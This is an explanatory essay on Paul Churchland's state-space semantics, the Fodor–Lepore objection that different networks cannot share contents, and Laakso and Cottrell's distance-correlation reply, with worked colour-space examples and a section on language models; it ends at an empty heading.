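# State-Space Semantics and Whether Different Neural Networks Can Share Contents

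## What does it mean to say that a network's contents lie in a geometric space?

State-space semantics is a theory of what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed it in the 1980s, and its best-known statements are in his books *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). Churchland took the artificial neural networks of the time as simplified models of the brain. He proposed that a state of such a network, or of a brain, represents what it does because of where it lies in a geometric space, relative to the other states the same system can enter. The Rutgers philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this leaves no sense in which two different networks, or two people, could represent the same thing. Churchland revised the theory over almost a decade of exchanges with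 them, and *Paul Churchland e a Problemática da Semântica dos Estados Mentais* (Ramalho, 2010) traces each version. Whether different networks can share contents has since become partly an empirical question, because researchers can now measure how similar the internal states of two networks are.

### Units, layers and points

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit has a number called its activation. The activations in the input layer come from outside the network (the brightness of a pixel, say). Each unit in a higher layer computes its activation by multiplying each activation in the layer below by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a fixed curve that keeps the result within bounds. Unit *j* therefore has the activation *f*(Σ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ), where the *x*ᵢ are the activations below, the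 *w*ⱼᵢ are the weights and *f* is the curve. Layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers.

In the kind of training relevant here, the network starts with random weights. A procedure compares its output with the correct answer, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of examples, the network gives mostly right answers, though nobody has told the hidden units what to respond to.

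The activations of one layer can be written as a list of numbers, called a vector. A layer of three units might have the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), which can also be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with three axes. This space is the layer's activation space. It has one axis per unit, and each input produces one point in it. Each axis is a neural dimension, meaning only that it records how active one unit is. A layer of 80 units has a space of 80 axes, which nobody can picture, but distance is calculated the same way as in two dimensions. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

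So far this is only a way of recording a network's states, and nobody disputes it. The philosophical question is about content, which is what a physical state represents, such as red or dogs. It is a physical fact that a layer holds the numbers 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If that pattern also represents red, a theory of content has to explain what makes it do so.

### Colours, tastes and faces

Colour was one of Churchland's favourite cases because the space is small. The human retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cone cell, and to a first approximation any colour that a person sees corresponds to a triple of responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and blue (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The distances between the three points are then:

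| | red | orange | blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 0 | 0.32 | 1.13 |
| orange | 0.32 | 0 | 1.10 |
| blue | 1.13 | 1.10 | 0 |

On Churchland's account, red lies near orange and far from blue in the brain's colour space, which matches how people judge the colours. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a review of the 1989 book, considered this match the main point in favour of Churchland's treatment. Churchland went as far as to identify the felt quality of seeing red with a pattern of neural activation at a particular place in that space. Critics answered that no pattern of activation could be a feeling. McCauley thought the identification was justified if it explained further facts about experience, and he counted the preservation of similarity relations as one such fact.

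Part of this has independent support. In *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, Horst (2005) examined case studies from vision science and concluded that they explain why human colours form the lopsided solid of the Munsell atlas (a standard arrangement by hue, lightness and strength) and why there is a pure yellow but no pure orange. But Horst held that the same science does not explain the feel of colour itself. The explanation of how colours are arranged is the relevant part for a theory of content, because a state space can represent that arrangement correctly.

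Other senses have larger spaces. Churchland's 1986 article "Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology" treats a taste as a point in a space with four axes, one for each of the sweet, sour, salty and bitter receptors (closing sections copied to a mailing list in Leitl 1997, *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*). Sweetness is a high value on one axis and low values on the other three. If people can distinguish only ten levels on each axis, they can distinguish 10⁴ tastes. A dog with seven kinds of smell receptor and thirty levels on each could distinguish about 22 billion odours.

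Faces can be represented in the same way, with perhaps twenty axes for features such as nose length and facial width. Five levels on each axis would give 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. According to Churchland, a photograph of the young Einstein resembles one of the old Einstein because the two occupy nearby positions in the viewer's space of faces. The 1995 book uses only three axes, for features such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the nose, so that the space can be drawn on a page as a box in which each face is a dot and similar faces are close together.

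In the taste and face examples, every axis is labelled from the start. Churchland assigns one axis to nose length, so a face's position on it represents the length of its nose. Such an axis is called a semantic dimension, meaning that it stands for a property, like hardness or colour, along which concepts can be placed. A trained network's hidden units have no labels, so the more informative example is one where somebody had to investigate what they represent.

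### What turned up inside NETtalk

NETtalk was a network that learned to pronounce written English. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built it in the mid-1980s, and Churchland relied on it heavily in the 1989 book. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) describes a version that took seven letters of text at a time as input, through seven groups of 29 units, and output the sound (the phoneme) of the middle letter. It had 80 hidden units between input and output. After ten passes through 16,000 dictionary words, it got 92% of phonemes right. On 1,000 words it had not been trained on, it got 90% of phonemes right but pronounced only 49% of whole words without a mistake.

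To see how the hidden layer organised the task, Rosenberg switched off learning, ran the 1,000 new words through, and averaged the hidden activations over every occasion on which the network correctly produced a given phoneme. That gave one 80-number vector for each of 48 phonemes. He then computed how strongly each pair of vectors correlated and let a clustering procedure merge the most similar items, step by step, until everything was in one tree. (Churchland's version of the result has 79 letter-to-sound pairs in place of the 48 phonemes.)

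The tree has two main branches, one containing only vowels and the other, with two exceptions, only consonants. Among the vowels, the next split separates sounds made with the tongue towards the front of the mouth from those made further back, and the split after that follows tongue height, although nobody had given the network any information about tongues. Rosenberg checked this pattern with a second method, reducing ten of the vowels to three statistical factors, and found that the factors predicted textbook values for tongue position and tongue height with a correlation of 0.96 each. Three predictors can fit ten data points fairly easily, so the agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than the high correlation.

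NETtalk had arranged its states along something like semantic dimensions, which were not the axes of any single unit. This is the best early evidence that a trained network's geometry carries information about its subject. But Rosenberg later found that much of the vowel structure is already present in the statistics of which vowels go with which spellings. The consonants group mainly by letter rather than by how the mouth makes them: the sounds that the letter "t" usually spells lie together, and so do the sounds of "n". A neighbourhood in NETtalk's space can therefore reflect what the output sounds like or what the input looks like, and we can't tell from the distances alone which of the two the network's states are about.

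### Concepts as regions, thinking as transformation

Churchland drew a general account of concepts from cases like these. Training divides a layer's activation space into regions, and a concept is one of these regions. Typical examples of a kind produce points near a central point, the prototype, while odd or damaged examples produce points further out. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, adapt a diagram from the 1989 book. It shows a box with three axes, divided in two by an irregular sheet, with a prototype on either side. Classifying something as A means producing a point on A's side of the sheet.

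This offers a simple explanation for some findings about human concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others showed that membership in everyday categories comes in degrees. For example, people rate a robin a better bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. A definition has trouble explaining this, since a penguin satisfies the definition of a bird exactly as well as a robin does. In a geometric space, the penguin's point lies further from the centre of the bird category. The same account explains similarity judgements, by treating two things as more alike the closer their points are.

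On this account, thinking is the transformation of one vector into another. The weights between two layers turn a pattern in the first into a pattern in the second, and so map a point in one space to a point in the next. In Churchland's 1986 example, a cat's hind leg has three joints, so any posture is a point in a space of three joint angles, and a full stride is a closed loop through that space. Controlling the leg means keeping the point on the loop. Recognising a face is likewise a transformation from a space of retinal patterns to a space of faces. In vector completion, a partial or noisy input still takes the network to the right region, as when a person recognises a friend half hidden behind a newspaper.

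State-space semantics was meant to replace an older view, defended by Fodor among others, that thought is the manipulation of sentence-like symbols. On that view, believing that snow is white means having an inner sentence with that meaning, and reasoning means deriving sentences from other sentences by rules. Churchland thought this described only a small and late part of cognition and left out infants, animals and most skills. McCauley adds some practical advantages that Churchland claimed for networks. A network can retrieve a memory without searching through a list, which fits the speed of human recall, and damage to a few connections makes its performance somewhat worse without erasing particular beliefs.

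In his 1989 book, Churchland locates a network's knowledge in its weights, because two networks that partition their spaces in nearly the same way may still react and learn differently when they meet something new. But he also says that people behave alike "because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned", whatever the differences between their synapses. McCauley noticed the tension between these two passages. An account of content has to rely on the second, because no two brains match connection by connection, and neither do two networks that learn the same task from different random starting points.

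### Vehicle and content

Most presentations of the view, including Churchland's, don't distinguish between two claims. The first is that activation patterns are the vehicles of content, meaning the physical items that carry it, as ink carries the meaning of a printed word. The second is that the patterns' relative positions fix their content. On this second claim, a pattern represents red because it lies close to the pattern for orange, far from the one for blue, and so on through the whole space.

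Someone can accept that activation vectors are the vehicles of content but deny that their relative positions determine what they represent. On a causal theory of content, for example, a pattern might represent dogs because dogs reliably cause it. Its position relative to the cat pattern would then be useful for predicting the network's mistakes, but would not be what makes the pattern about dogs. Churchland rejected theories of this kind. He granted, as McCauley reports, that a rich web of causes ties language to the world, but he denied that any single relation of cause or reference links each term to its object. On his view, a term refers, so far as it refers at all, because of its place in a larger framework.

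Evidence that neural states can be described as points in a space is easily mistaken for evidence that their positions determine what they represent. Doris Tsao and Le Chang recorded from 205 neurons in the face-selective areas of two macaques while the animals looked at 2,000 computer-generated faces, each with known coordinates on 50 axes. According to Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece*, every cell fired in proportion to a face's coordinate along one axis and did not respond to changes that the axis did not capture. An axis might combine nose width with eye size, so the axes are less tidy than the features in Churchland's drawing, but the results strongly support the general idea of a face as a point in a space of neural responses. They do not show whether a face's position relative to other faces is what makes the neural state represent that face, because a causal theorist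 would have predicted the same recordings.

The second claim makes the theory holistic, meaning that the content of one state depends on its relations to many or all of the system's other states. In the colour table, on a strict reading, the content of the red state is given by its row of distances, 0.32 from orange and 1.13 from blue. If further training moves blue to (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and leaves the other two where they were, the red state keeps the same activations and still responds to the same tomatoes, but its distance from blue drops to 0.71. Its row has changed, and so, strictly, has what it represents. Adding a new colour would also change the row, by making it longer. In a real network with thousands of concepts, learning almost anything would slightly change the content of almost every state.

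Churchland could accept this holism, since he had defended holism about the meaning of scientific terms well before he took up neural networks. Holism is also part of the standard description of his view. The summary of the chapter *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012, first published in print in 2005) describes the view as "at once holistic, prototype-based, and neurally reductionist". A holist can loosen the strict reading and require only that two rows be similar. That raises the question, which Fodor and Lepore pressed, of how to compare rows from two systems that have different units and different stocks of concepts. Churchland's later account of content is partly an answer to them.

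### Does the framework fit language models?

The early proposal contained little about language. In the closing pages of the 1986 article (in Leitl's copy), Churchland suggests that all grammatical English sentences might lie on a single surface in a high-dimensional space, with the logical relations between them appearing as spatial relations. He adds that he does not know how to do this.

Large language models, which are networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, have made the idea look less fanciful. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Matthew Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University Carbondale whose dissertation Churchland supervised, argued that Churchland's framework is the place to start in thinking about these models. His main point is that Churchland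 first developed his ideas for artificial networks, then extended them to brains on the hypothesis that brains are similar. If that hypothesis fails, the account of artificial networks still stands. Churchland's account holds that a network's layers contain maps of the similarities and differences in whatever the network learned from, and that concepts are dense regions of those maps. Brown argues that people who say language models merely mimic reasoning often assume that reasoning must consist of sentence-like steps, an assumption Churchland attacked. If Churchland is right, moving vectors through such a map is reasoning, and the map is the model of the world that critics say these systems lack.

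Brown concedes that current networks differ from those Churchland wrote about, which predate deep learning (which Brown dates to 2012) and the transformer (the 2017 design behind current language models). Churchland relied on recurrent networks, which feed their own states back into themselves, to account for processes that unfold in time. Transformers handle some of these processes by other means, which makes them less like brains. Brown thinks these changes matter little philosophically, because networks still represent things in layers of units joined by weights, though he expects that details of Churchland's account will need revision. One such detail is the idea that each input is represented by a single point. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment at every layer, and each vector shifts with the surrounding text, so locating the concept *dog* requires choosing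 a layer and averaging over many contexts, much as Rosenberg averaged over phonemes.

Brown grants another difference that is harder to set aside, which is that Churchland's networks took in images, sounds or tastes, while a language model takes in mostly text. Brown replies that human writing has structure, that a model trained on it will build maps of that structure, and that if the writing embeds knowledge of the world, the maps will embed some of it too. This makes a decent case that language models have the right vehicles, usefully arranged. It gives much less support to the claim that the arrangement fixes content, for which Brown relies on Churchland and offers no new argument. A model could place "red" nearer to "orange" than to "blue" purely from how people write about colours, even if nothing in it had ever responded to one. Brown allows that such knowledge is secondhand and comes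 through a medium that Churchland often criticised as a poor way of representing the world.

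## Why did Fodor and Lepore say that different networks could not share contents?

If a state's content depends on its place among all of a system's other states, two systems will hardly ever share a content, because no two have learned exactly the same things. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, calls this the major problem with holism. Psychologists generalise about people who share beliefs and fears, and a law about people who are afraid of dogs would apply to almost nobody if each person's thought about dogs had its own content. Block also sees a difficulty when one person accepts a sentence and later rejects it. This changes the inferences in which the sentence figures and so, for a holist, its meaning, which makes it hard to see how the person could have changed their mind about the same claim.

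Many holists reply that similar contents are enough. Fodor and Lepore noted in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) that this assumption was widespread, and they credited Churchland with a definite proposal for justifying it. Fonseca explains in *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica* that the proposal is attractive because it replaces the vague phrase "similar in meaning" with a number, the distance between concepts in a space. In chapter 6 of their book, Fodor and Lepore argue that no such number is available for comparing concepts in two different minds.

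### The argument step by step

The central passage, which Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote from the book, comes down to this:

1. Two concepts are similar in content insofar as they occupy similar positions in the same state space.
2. Two state spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
3. The dimensions in question are semantic dimensions, so two of them are the same only if they stand for the same property.
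4. So nobody can say that your concept resembles mine without an account of when a dimension of your space means the same as a dimension of mine.
5. But the point of appealing to similarity was to do without an account of when two things mean the same.

Churchland therefore has, in their words, "the old semantic identity problem back again". The argument does not affect comparisons within a single network. Red can be closer to orange than to blue in my space whatever anyone else's space is like.

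Ramalho reports that Fodor and Lepore also rejected a weaker version of the second step, which would require only that the two spaces be similar. They argued that things are similar only in some respect, so one would have to name that respect and hold it fixed across both spaces. For example, the colour space and Churchland's drawing of face space both have three axes, but this does not show whether they share any contents.

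They also denied that the geometry was very new. An older theory treats a concept as a bundle of yes-or-no features, so that BACHELOR might consist of human, adult, male and unmarried. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) points out that a semantic dimension is just a feature that comes in degrees, and that the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had put words into such spaces long before Churchland. If the bundle theory can't explain when two people have the same feature, the geometric theory can't explain when they have the same dimension. The 1999 article restates the 1992 case as three questions about dimensions.

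### Which dimensions count

Distances in a space depend on which axes it has. Fodor and Lepore take Churchland's space of faces and replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner. Two faces that look alike may now be far apart, so the distances no longer predict which faces people find similar. For faces, a psychologist can at least test the axes and keep those that predict people's judgements.

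It is harder to say what should count as an axis and what as a point. A theorist could place APPLE in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, but there is no clear reason to do this rather than place RED in a space of fruits, since typical red is the colour of apples. Defenders of definitions faced the same puzzle over whether to define "mother" in terms of "parent" or the other way round. Adding more axes does not help, because the theory relates concepts to one another through the axes but does not explain how the axes are related. Each concept made into an axis is one more whose relations to the others go unexplained, and if every concept had its own axis, we would learn from the theory only that "dog" means dog.

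Park (2012), in *The Churchlands' Theory of Representation and the Semantics*, sides with Churchland here because a network forms its own criteria of similarity as it learns. This fairly answers the worry that a theorist picks the axes arbitrarily. For example, nobody decided that NETtalk should sort its vowels by tongue height. But two networks that learn separately form two sets of criteria, and Fodor and Lepore wanted to know when those sets agree.

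The concept DOG shows why Fodor and Lepore thought the problem was so deep. In the colour space, all three axes matter. But in their 1992 chapter (as Ramalho recounts it), they say that a space containing DOG must have an axis for being an animal and need not have one for typically having a wet nose. The natural explanation is that "dogs are animals" is true because of what "dog" means, while someone could understand the word without knowing that dogs have wet noses. Philosophers call truths of the first kind analytic and the rest synthetic. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine argued that nobody had drawn this line in a principled way, because every attempt to explain "true by meaning" relied on a notion of sameness of meaning that also needed explaining. Fodor and Lepore thought Quine was right. Holists about meaning would find it hard to disagree, since they hold that all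 of a person's beliefs help to fix what the person's words mean.

Fodor and Lepore next argue that even if somebody solved that problem and listed the axes that two people must share in order to share DOG, the two people would still place DOG differently on those axes. A vet knows different things about dogs from somebody who has only met them in the park, so their DOG points will differ. This is the problem of collateral information, meaning beliefs about a thing that differ between people who seem to share the concept of it. One could compare only the axes on which personal history makes no difference, but separating those axes from the others would again require the line between meaning and fact.

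### What gives a dimension its own meaning

Placing ROCK high on a hardness axis in effect makes the inference from "it is a rock" to "it is hard" part of the content of ROCK, even if only as a statistical tendency. This works only if the axis itself means hardness. The axis can't get that meaning from its relation to ROCK, because that would be circular. If it gets its meaning from its position in another space, the axes of that space need meanings too, and so on without end. Some axes must therefore get their meaning in another way, and Fodor and Lepore see only two possibilities, both of which are problems for Churchland.

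One way to settle when two creatures have the same state space is to allow only sensory properties as axes. On this view, red, sour and loud get their meaning from the receptors that respond to them, and every other concept is a combination of such properties. This is an old empiricist doctrine, and Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland, like many cognitive scientists, believed it deep down. Fonseca reports that Fodor and Lepore accept that creatures would share a space if their sense organs were identical in every detail, though no two people meet that condition. Their main objection is that the doctrine is false. The concepts UNCLE and AUNT are similar because both involve kinship, which does not show in how uncles and aunts look or sound.

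The other candidate is a causal theory, on which the redness axis means redness because red things cause activity along it, whether or not redness is a simple sensation. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, and Fodor himself defended a causal theory of content. But they ask why the theory should apply only to the axes. If red things can give RED its content, then dogs can give DOG its content, and DOG's position in the space isn't needed to explain that content.

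Churchland might answer that the causal path from dogs to DOG runs through many intermediate states, whereas the path from red light to a retinal cell is short, so causes can fix the content of the axes but not of anything further in. That gives him a reason to stop using causes there, but it puts the stopping point at the senses, which is the empiricism he was trying to avoid. I think this is the strongest part of Fodor and Lepore's case. It shows that Churchland needs a reason for not using causes everywhere, but it doesn't show that a causal theory of DOG would succeed or rule out that causes and relations to other states fix content together.

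### Nebraska, Guadalajara and the well-read engineer

The remaining question is how to compare concepts across spaces that have different axes. In Fodor and Lepore's example, your concept of Nebraska is just like mine except that you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara, so your space has an axis for nearness to Guadalajara that mine lacks.

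Suppose we both place Nebraska at (0.5, 0.9, 0.6) on axes for size, flatness and coldness, but you also have the Guadalajara axis, on which you place it at 0.4. To calculate the distance between our points, we have to subtract my coordinate from yours on every axis, but I have no coordinate on the fourth. If we drop that axis, the distance is 0 and we have the very same concept, but we would be ruling that your belief about Guadalajara is no part of what you mean by "Nebraska". If we instead enter a 0 for me, the distance is 0.4, but we would be treating me as believing that Nebraska is as far from Guadalajara as a place can be, and I have no such belief. Nothing in the geometry determines which rule to use. Fodor and Lepore call similarity between spaces with different axes "undefined".

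How much this matters depends on how many axes the two people share. If they agree on a thousand axes that run from 0 to 1 and differ over one, any sensible rule puts their points at most 1 apart, in a space whose opposite corners are about 32 apart. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, replied to the 1992 book that holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe in principle but can avoid them in practice. Arithmetic of this sort would support him for people with broadly similar lives. It would support him less where many axes differ, as they might between the vet and the dog-walker, or between a modern chemist and someone in antiquity thinking about water, because the answer then depends on which rule is used.

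Two people can also share every axis and still disagree about how much each one counts. In another of Fodor and Lepore's cases, you and I both think literacy is relevant to what philosophers and engineers are like, but I think it matters a lot for philosophers and little for engineers, and you think the reverse. Suppose we both put the typical engineer at 0.8 for literacy, and consider an engineer who scores 0.2. If I give literacy a weight of 0.1 for engineers, this person is about 0.19 from my typical engineer on that axis (the root of 0.1 × 0.36). If you give it 0.9, the same person is 0.57 from yours, so the engineer seems fairly normal to me and odd to you. Yet our two typical engineers have the same coordinates, so the ordinary distance between our concepts is 0. A measure that took the weights into account would need a way to compare differences in weight with differences in position,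 and Fodor and Lepore ask what principle could determine it.

If concepts belong to systems of belief, two people might share a concept by sharing enough of the relevant beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply that this requires saying which beliefs are relevant, which in turn requires the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine attacked. Without that distinction, they argue, it is hard to avoid requiring the two people to share all their beliefs.

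### Churchland's replies up to 1996

Churchland's *State-space semantics and meaning holism* (1993) answered the book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, and Fodor and Lepore responded in the same volume. McCauley's 1996 collection *The Churchlands and Their Critics* included the critique, texts with the same titles as the two 1993 replies, and a second reply by Churchland. Churchland published a longer answer in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1998, and Fodor and Lepore replied in the same journal in 1999 with "All at Sea".

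In the first reply, Churchland did not take the objections one at a time. Ramalho, who works from the 1996 printing, reports that Churchland conceded a good deal. He agreed that sameness of content becomes far harder to achieve when representations have millions of dimensions and one person's neurons don't pair off with another's, but he denied that sameness of content required such pairing. He also denied being an empiricist. He held that two creatures could share essentially the same network of concepts without having any sense organs in common, so he did not define a shared space by identical sense organs.

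Instead of matching axes, he proposed comparing the effects that a pattern of activation has inside each creature and on its behaviour. A pattern in the DOG region might lead a creature to expect barking and to reach down or back away. On this view, two creatures that have similar expectations and behave similarly around the same thing have similar concepts of it, whatever their neurons are like.

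Fodor and Lepore answered that this only moved the problem, because someone now has to say when two effects are the same and which effects belong to the concept. The problem of collateral information also returns, since the vet and the dog-walker expect and do different things when they see a limping dog. Ramalho, who defends Churchland's later theory, calls this version notoriously fragile. It also gives up much of what was distinctive about state-space semantics, because a concept's position no longer fixes its content. The result is close to the familiar view that a state's content is its role in inference and action.

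In his second reply of 1996, Churchland made a different argument that bears more directly on the 1992 one. He pointed to how trained networks represent things. One example, which Fonseca discusses, is a network that Garrison Cottrell and colleagues built to recognise faces, with about 4,096 input units, 80 hidden units and 8 output units. Nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to the width of the nose or the size of the mouth. Churchland had published pictures of what six of the hidden units respond to, and each is a blurry pattern that covers the whole face and has no name. Yet together the 80 units tell faces apart almost without error. Churchland held that neural networks normally use such distributed coding. He added that theories of meaning like Fodor and Lepore's start from words and sentences, or from thoughts modelled on them, whereas he was describing a kind of cognition found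 throughout the animal kingdom, of which human language is a late product.

Fonseca concludes that the objections don't apply to Churchland's theory. If the axes of a hidden layer have no meaning that can be put into words, it makes no sense to ask whether an axis in one network means the same as an axis in another. But he thinks this defence limits what Churchland can claim. A pattern that merely responds to a stimulus is not yet a concept, because a creature must be able to recall and use a concept when the stimulus is gone. Fonseca therefore thinks that Churchland can have either a theory of what goes on beneath language or a rival to Fodor and Lepore's kind of semantics, but not both, and that at times he wanted both.

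### Do two spaces need the same dimensions?

Distributed coding does count against the third step of the 1992 argument, that the axes stand for properties. That step fits the tastes and faces whose axes Churchland had labelled himself, but not a trained hidden layer. Still, Fonseca's conclusion is too strong. As NETtalk's vowels showed, a trained network can have semantic dimensions that don't line up with its neural ones, and it is reasonable to ask whether two networks have the same semantic dimensions.

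Fodor and Lepore had also foreseen the retreat to neural axes. If Churchland stipulates that his axes stand only for neurological or psychophysical quantities, they wrote in the critique as printed in 1996, then he is sorting mental states by their causes and not by their contents, and has no theory of meaning at all. (They built this into a general distinction between neural and semantic spaces in 1999.)

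The second step, that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are, looks weaker still. It is true if a concept's position means its coordinates, but position can also mean distance from the other points. If we list the three cone responses in the earlier colour triples in a different order, red goes from (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), and orange and blue change in the same way. Each point moves, but the distances between them stay the same. The same triangle would also fit into a space with a thousand axes. Laakso and Cottrell reject the second step on this ground. They hold that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations, so nobody needs to know what the axes mean or how many there are. They proposed measuring this with distance correlation, which Churchland adopted in 1998.

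That also weakens Fodor and Lepore's reply to anyone who asks only for similar spaces. They were right that things must be similar in some respect, and that the respect must be the same on both sides. But they assumed that it had to be a shared meaning. It can also be a pattern of distances, and two lists of distances can be compared without settling what anything means.

Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, warns against taking this as a complete answer. He quotes Fodor and Lepore's remark that, if a node's connections to the rest of a network fix what it is, "only identical networks can token nodes of the same type". Their immediate target was Quine's picture of belief as a web, but Calvo Garzon thinks the remark applies equally to state spaces. On his reading, they were asking what it is to have the same concept, and they never denied that somebody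 could measure how alike two networks are. Such a measurement answers their question only for someone who already holds that content is nothing more than a pattern of distances. Laakso and Cottrell do hold this, so their answer to the 1992 argument depends on that claim about content.

Comparing distances instead of coordinates does not solve the Nebraska case either. You have a point for Guadalajara and I have none, so your list of distances from Nebraska has an entry that mine lacks. Nothing in either list determines whether the missing entry makes our Nebraska contents different.

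## Can comparing distances answer the objection?

Laakso and Cottrell saw two claims in the objection. The first is that, on Churchland's view, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. The second is that nobody could ever determine whether two spaces contain the same relations, or even similar ones. They accepted the first claim and set out to refute the second by giving a method for comparing the relations in two spaces.

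Cluster trees like the one Rosenberg drew for NETtalk already allowed a rough comparison of two networks. A researcher could give both networks the same inputs and look at how similar their trees were. But Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to measure the similarity of two trees, so they worked with the distances themselves.

### Correlating two lists of distances

The method starts with a set of stimuli that both networks receive. For each stimulus, the experimenter records the activations of one layer in network A and one layer in network B, and then calculates the distance between every two points within each network. With *m* stimuli there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. This produces two lists of that length, in which entries at the same place belong to the same pair of stimuli. The last step is to calculate the correlation between the lists:

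*r* = Σ(*a*ₖ − *ā*)(*b*ₖ − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₖ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ₖ − *b̄*)²]

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the distances between the *k*th pair of stimuli in A and in B, and *ā* and *b̄* are the average distances in each network. The result is 1 if the distances in one network increase exactly linearly with those in the other, 0 if the two sets of distances have no linear relation, and negative if pairs that are close in one network tend to be far apart in the other. The procedure requires knowing which stimulus produced each point, which an experimenter knows.

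Take two tiny networks that respond to four colours. Network A has two units and puts red at (0, 0), orange at (1, 0), green at (0, 2) and blue at (1, 2). Network B has three units and puts red at (5, 5, 5), orange at (5, 7, 5), green at (9, 5, 5) and blue at (9, 7, 5). The distances are:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red and orange | 1 | 2 |
| red and green | 2 | 4 |
| red and blue | 2.24 | 4.47 |
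| orange and green | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| orange and blue | 2 | 4 |
| green and blue | 1 | 2 |

Every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the average distance and each distance's difference from the average are also twice as large. If *S* is the sum of the squared differences in A, the numerator of the correlation formula is 2*S* and the denominator is √(*S* × 4*S*) = 2*S*, so the correlation is exactly 1.

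The activations themselves look nothing alike. To get from A to B, we have to swap the two axes, double every coordinate, add 5, and attach a third unit whose activation is always 5. But distances stay the same when a whole set of points shifts, rotates or flips into its mirror image, and taking the correlation removes any difference in overall size. None of these four changes affects which colours are near which. Nobody had to match a unit of A with a unit of B, or say what any unit stands for. (For the same reason, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, later proposed a comparison of this kind for relating brain recordings to computational models.)

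Uneven changes do affect the comparison. If the first unit of A becomes four times as active while the second stays the same, red ends up closer to green than to orange, and the correlation between the old and new versions of A is −0.16.

Correlation is still slightly too weak a test. It ignores overall size, as Laakso and Cottrell wanted, but it also ignores any constant added to every distance. Another network with three units could put red at (0, 0, 0), orange at (2.61, 3.03, 0), green at (2.61, 0, 4.27) and blue at (0, 3.03, 4.27). Its distances are those of network A with 3 added to each, so its correlation with A is also 1, apart from rounding. But A's points form a flat rectangle, while these form a tetrahedron. In A, red is more than twice as far from blue as from orange, while here it is only about 1.3 times as far. A perfect correlation therefore does not guarantee that the points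 stand in the same distance relations, which was Laakso and Cottrell's criterion for shared content. Trained networks are unlikely to differ by exactly a constant, and dividing each list by its average and then comparing the entries directly would avoid the problem.

### Networks with different colour senses

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sort colours. Their data were spectrophotometer readings of how much light each of 627 colour samples reflects at each wavelength. Each network had three hidden units and had to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they presented the samples in four encodings.

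| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 12 | Twelve of the readings for the sample, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same twelve readings, each as an eight-digit binary number |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same twelve readings, each spread over five units that respond to different levels |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's number in the file, from 001 to 627 |

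The sequential encoding contains no direct information about light. A network can learn from it only because the file lists the samples by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on. Its geometry is also odd, since sample 245 is exactly as close to sample 345 as to sample 244. Each pair differs by one in a single digit.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights, for up to 10,000 passes through the training samples. They then compared the networks' hidden layers by correlating the distances between activations for every pair of samples, 196,251 distances per network. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87, and those across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8. Correlations between the sequential networks and the others were somewhat lower. Laakso and Cottrell concluded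 that two individuals who categorise things in the same way can have similar representations even if their sensory systems differ.

How much this supports Laakso and Cottrell depends on how different the sensory systems were. They had expected the encodings to be quite unlike one another, and they checked this by applying distance correlation to the input patterns. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of almost 1, so these two species had nearly the same senses. The binary inputs are a better test, since their correlation with the other two was about 0.6, while the correlation between hidden layers was more than 0.8. The sequential inputs were almost uncorrelated with the rest, so the hidden layers of those networks were much more similar to the others than their inputs were, though they did not get as close.

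The task also makes high correlations easy to get. A network that sorts samples into five colours is likely to group the samples of each colour together in its hidden layer, so distances within a colour will be short in every network and distances between colours long. Suppose that five equally large groups of samples each shrink to a single point, and that the distances between the five points average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The distances in two such networks will have a correlation of about 0.76 even if the distances between colours in one are unrelated to those in the other. For example, one network could have red next to purple and the other could have red next to green. A correlation just above 0.8 therefore shows that two networks group the samples alike, but it is much weaker evidence that they arrange the groups alike, which state-space semantics requires.

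### What the figure of 0.3 means

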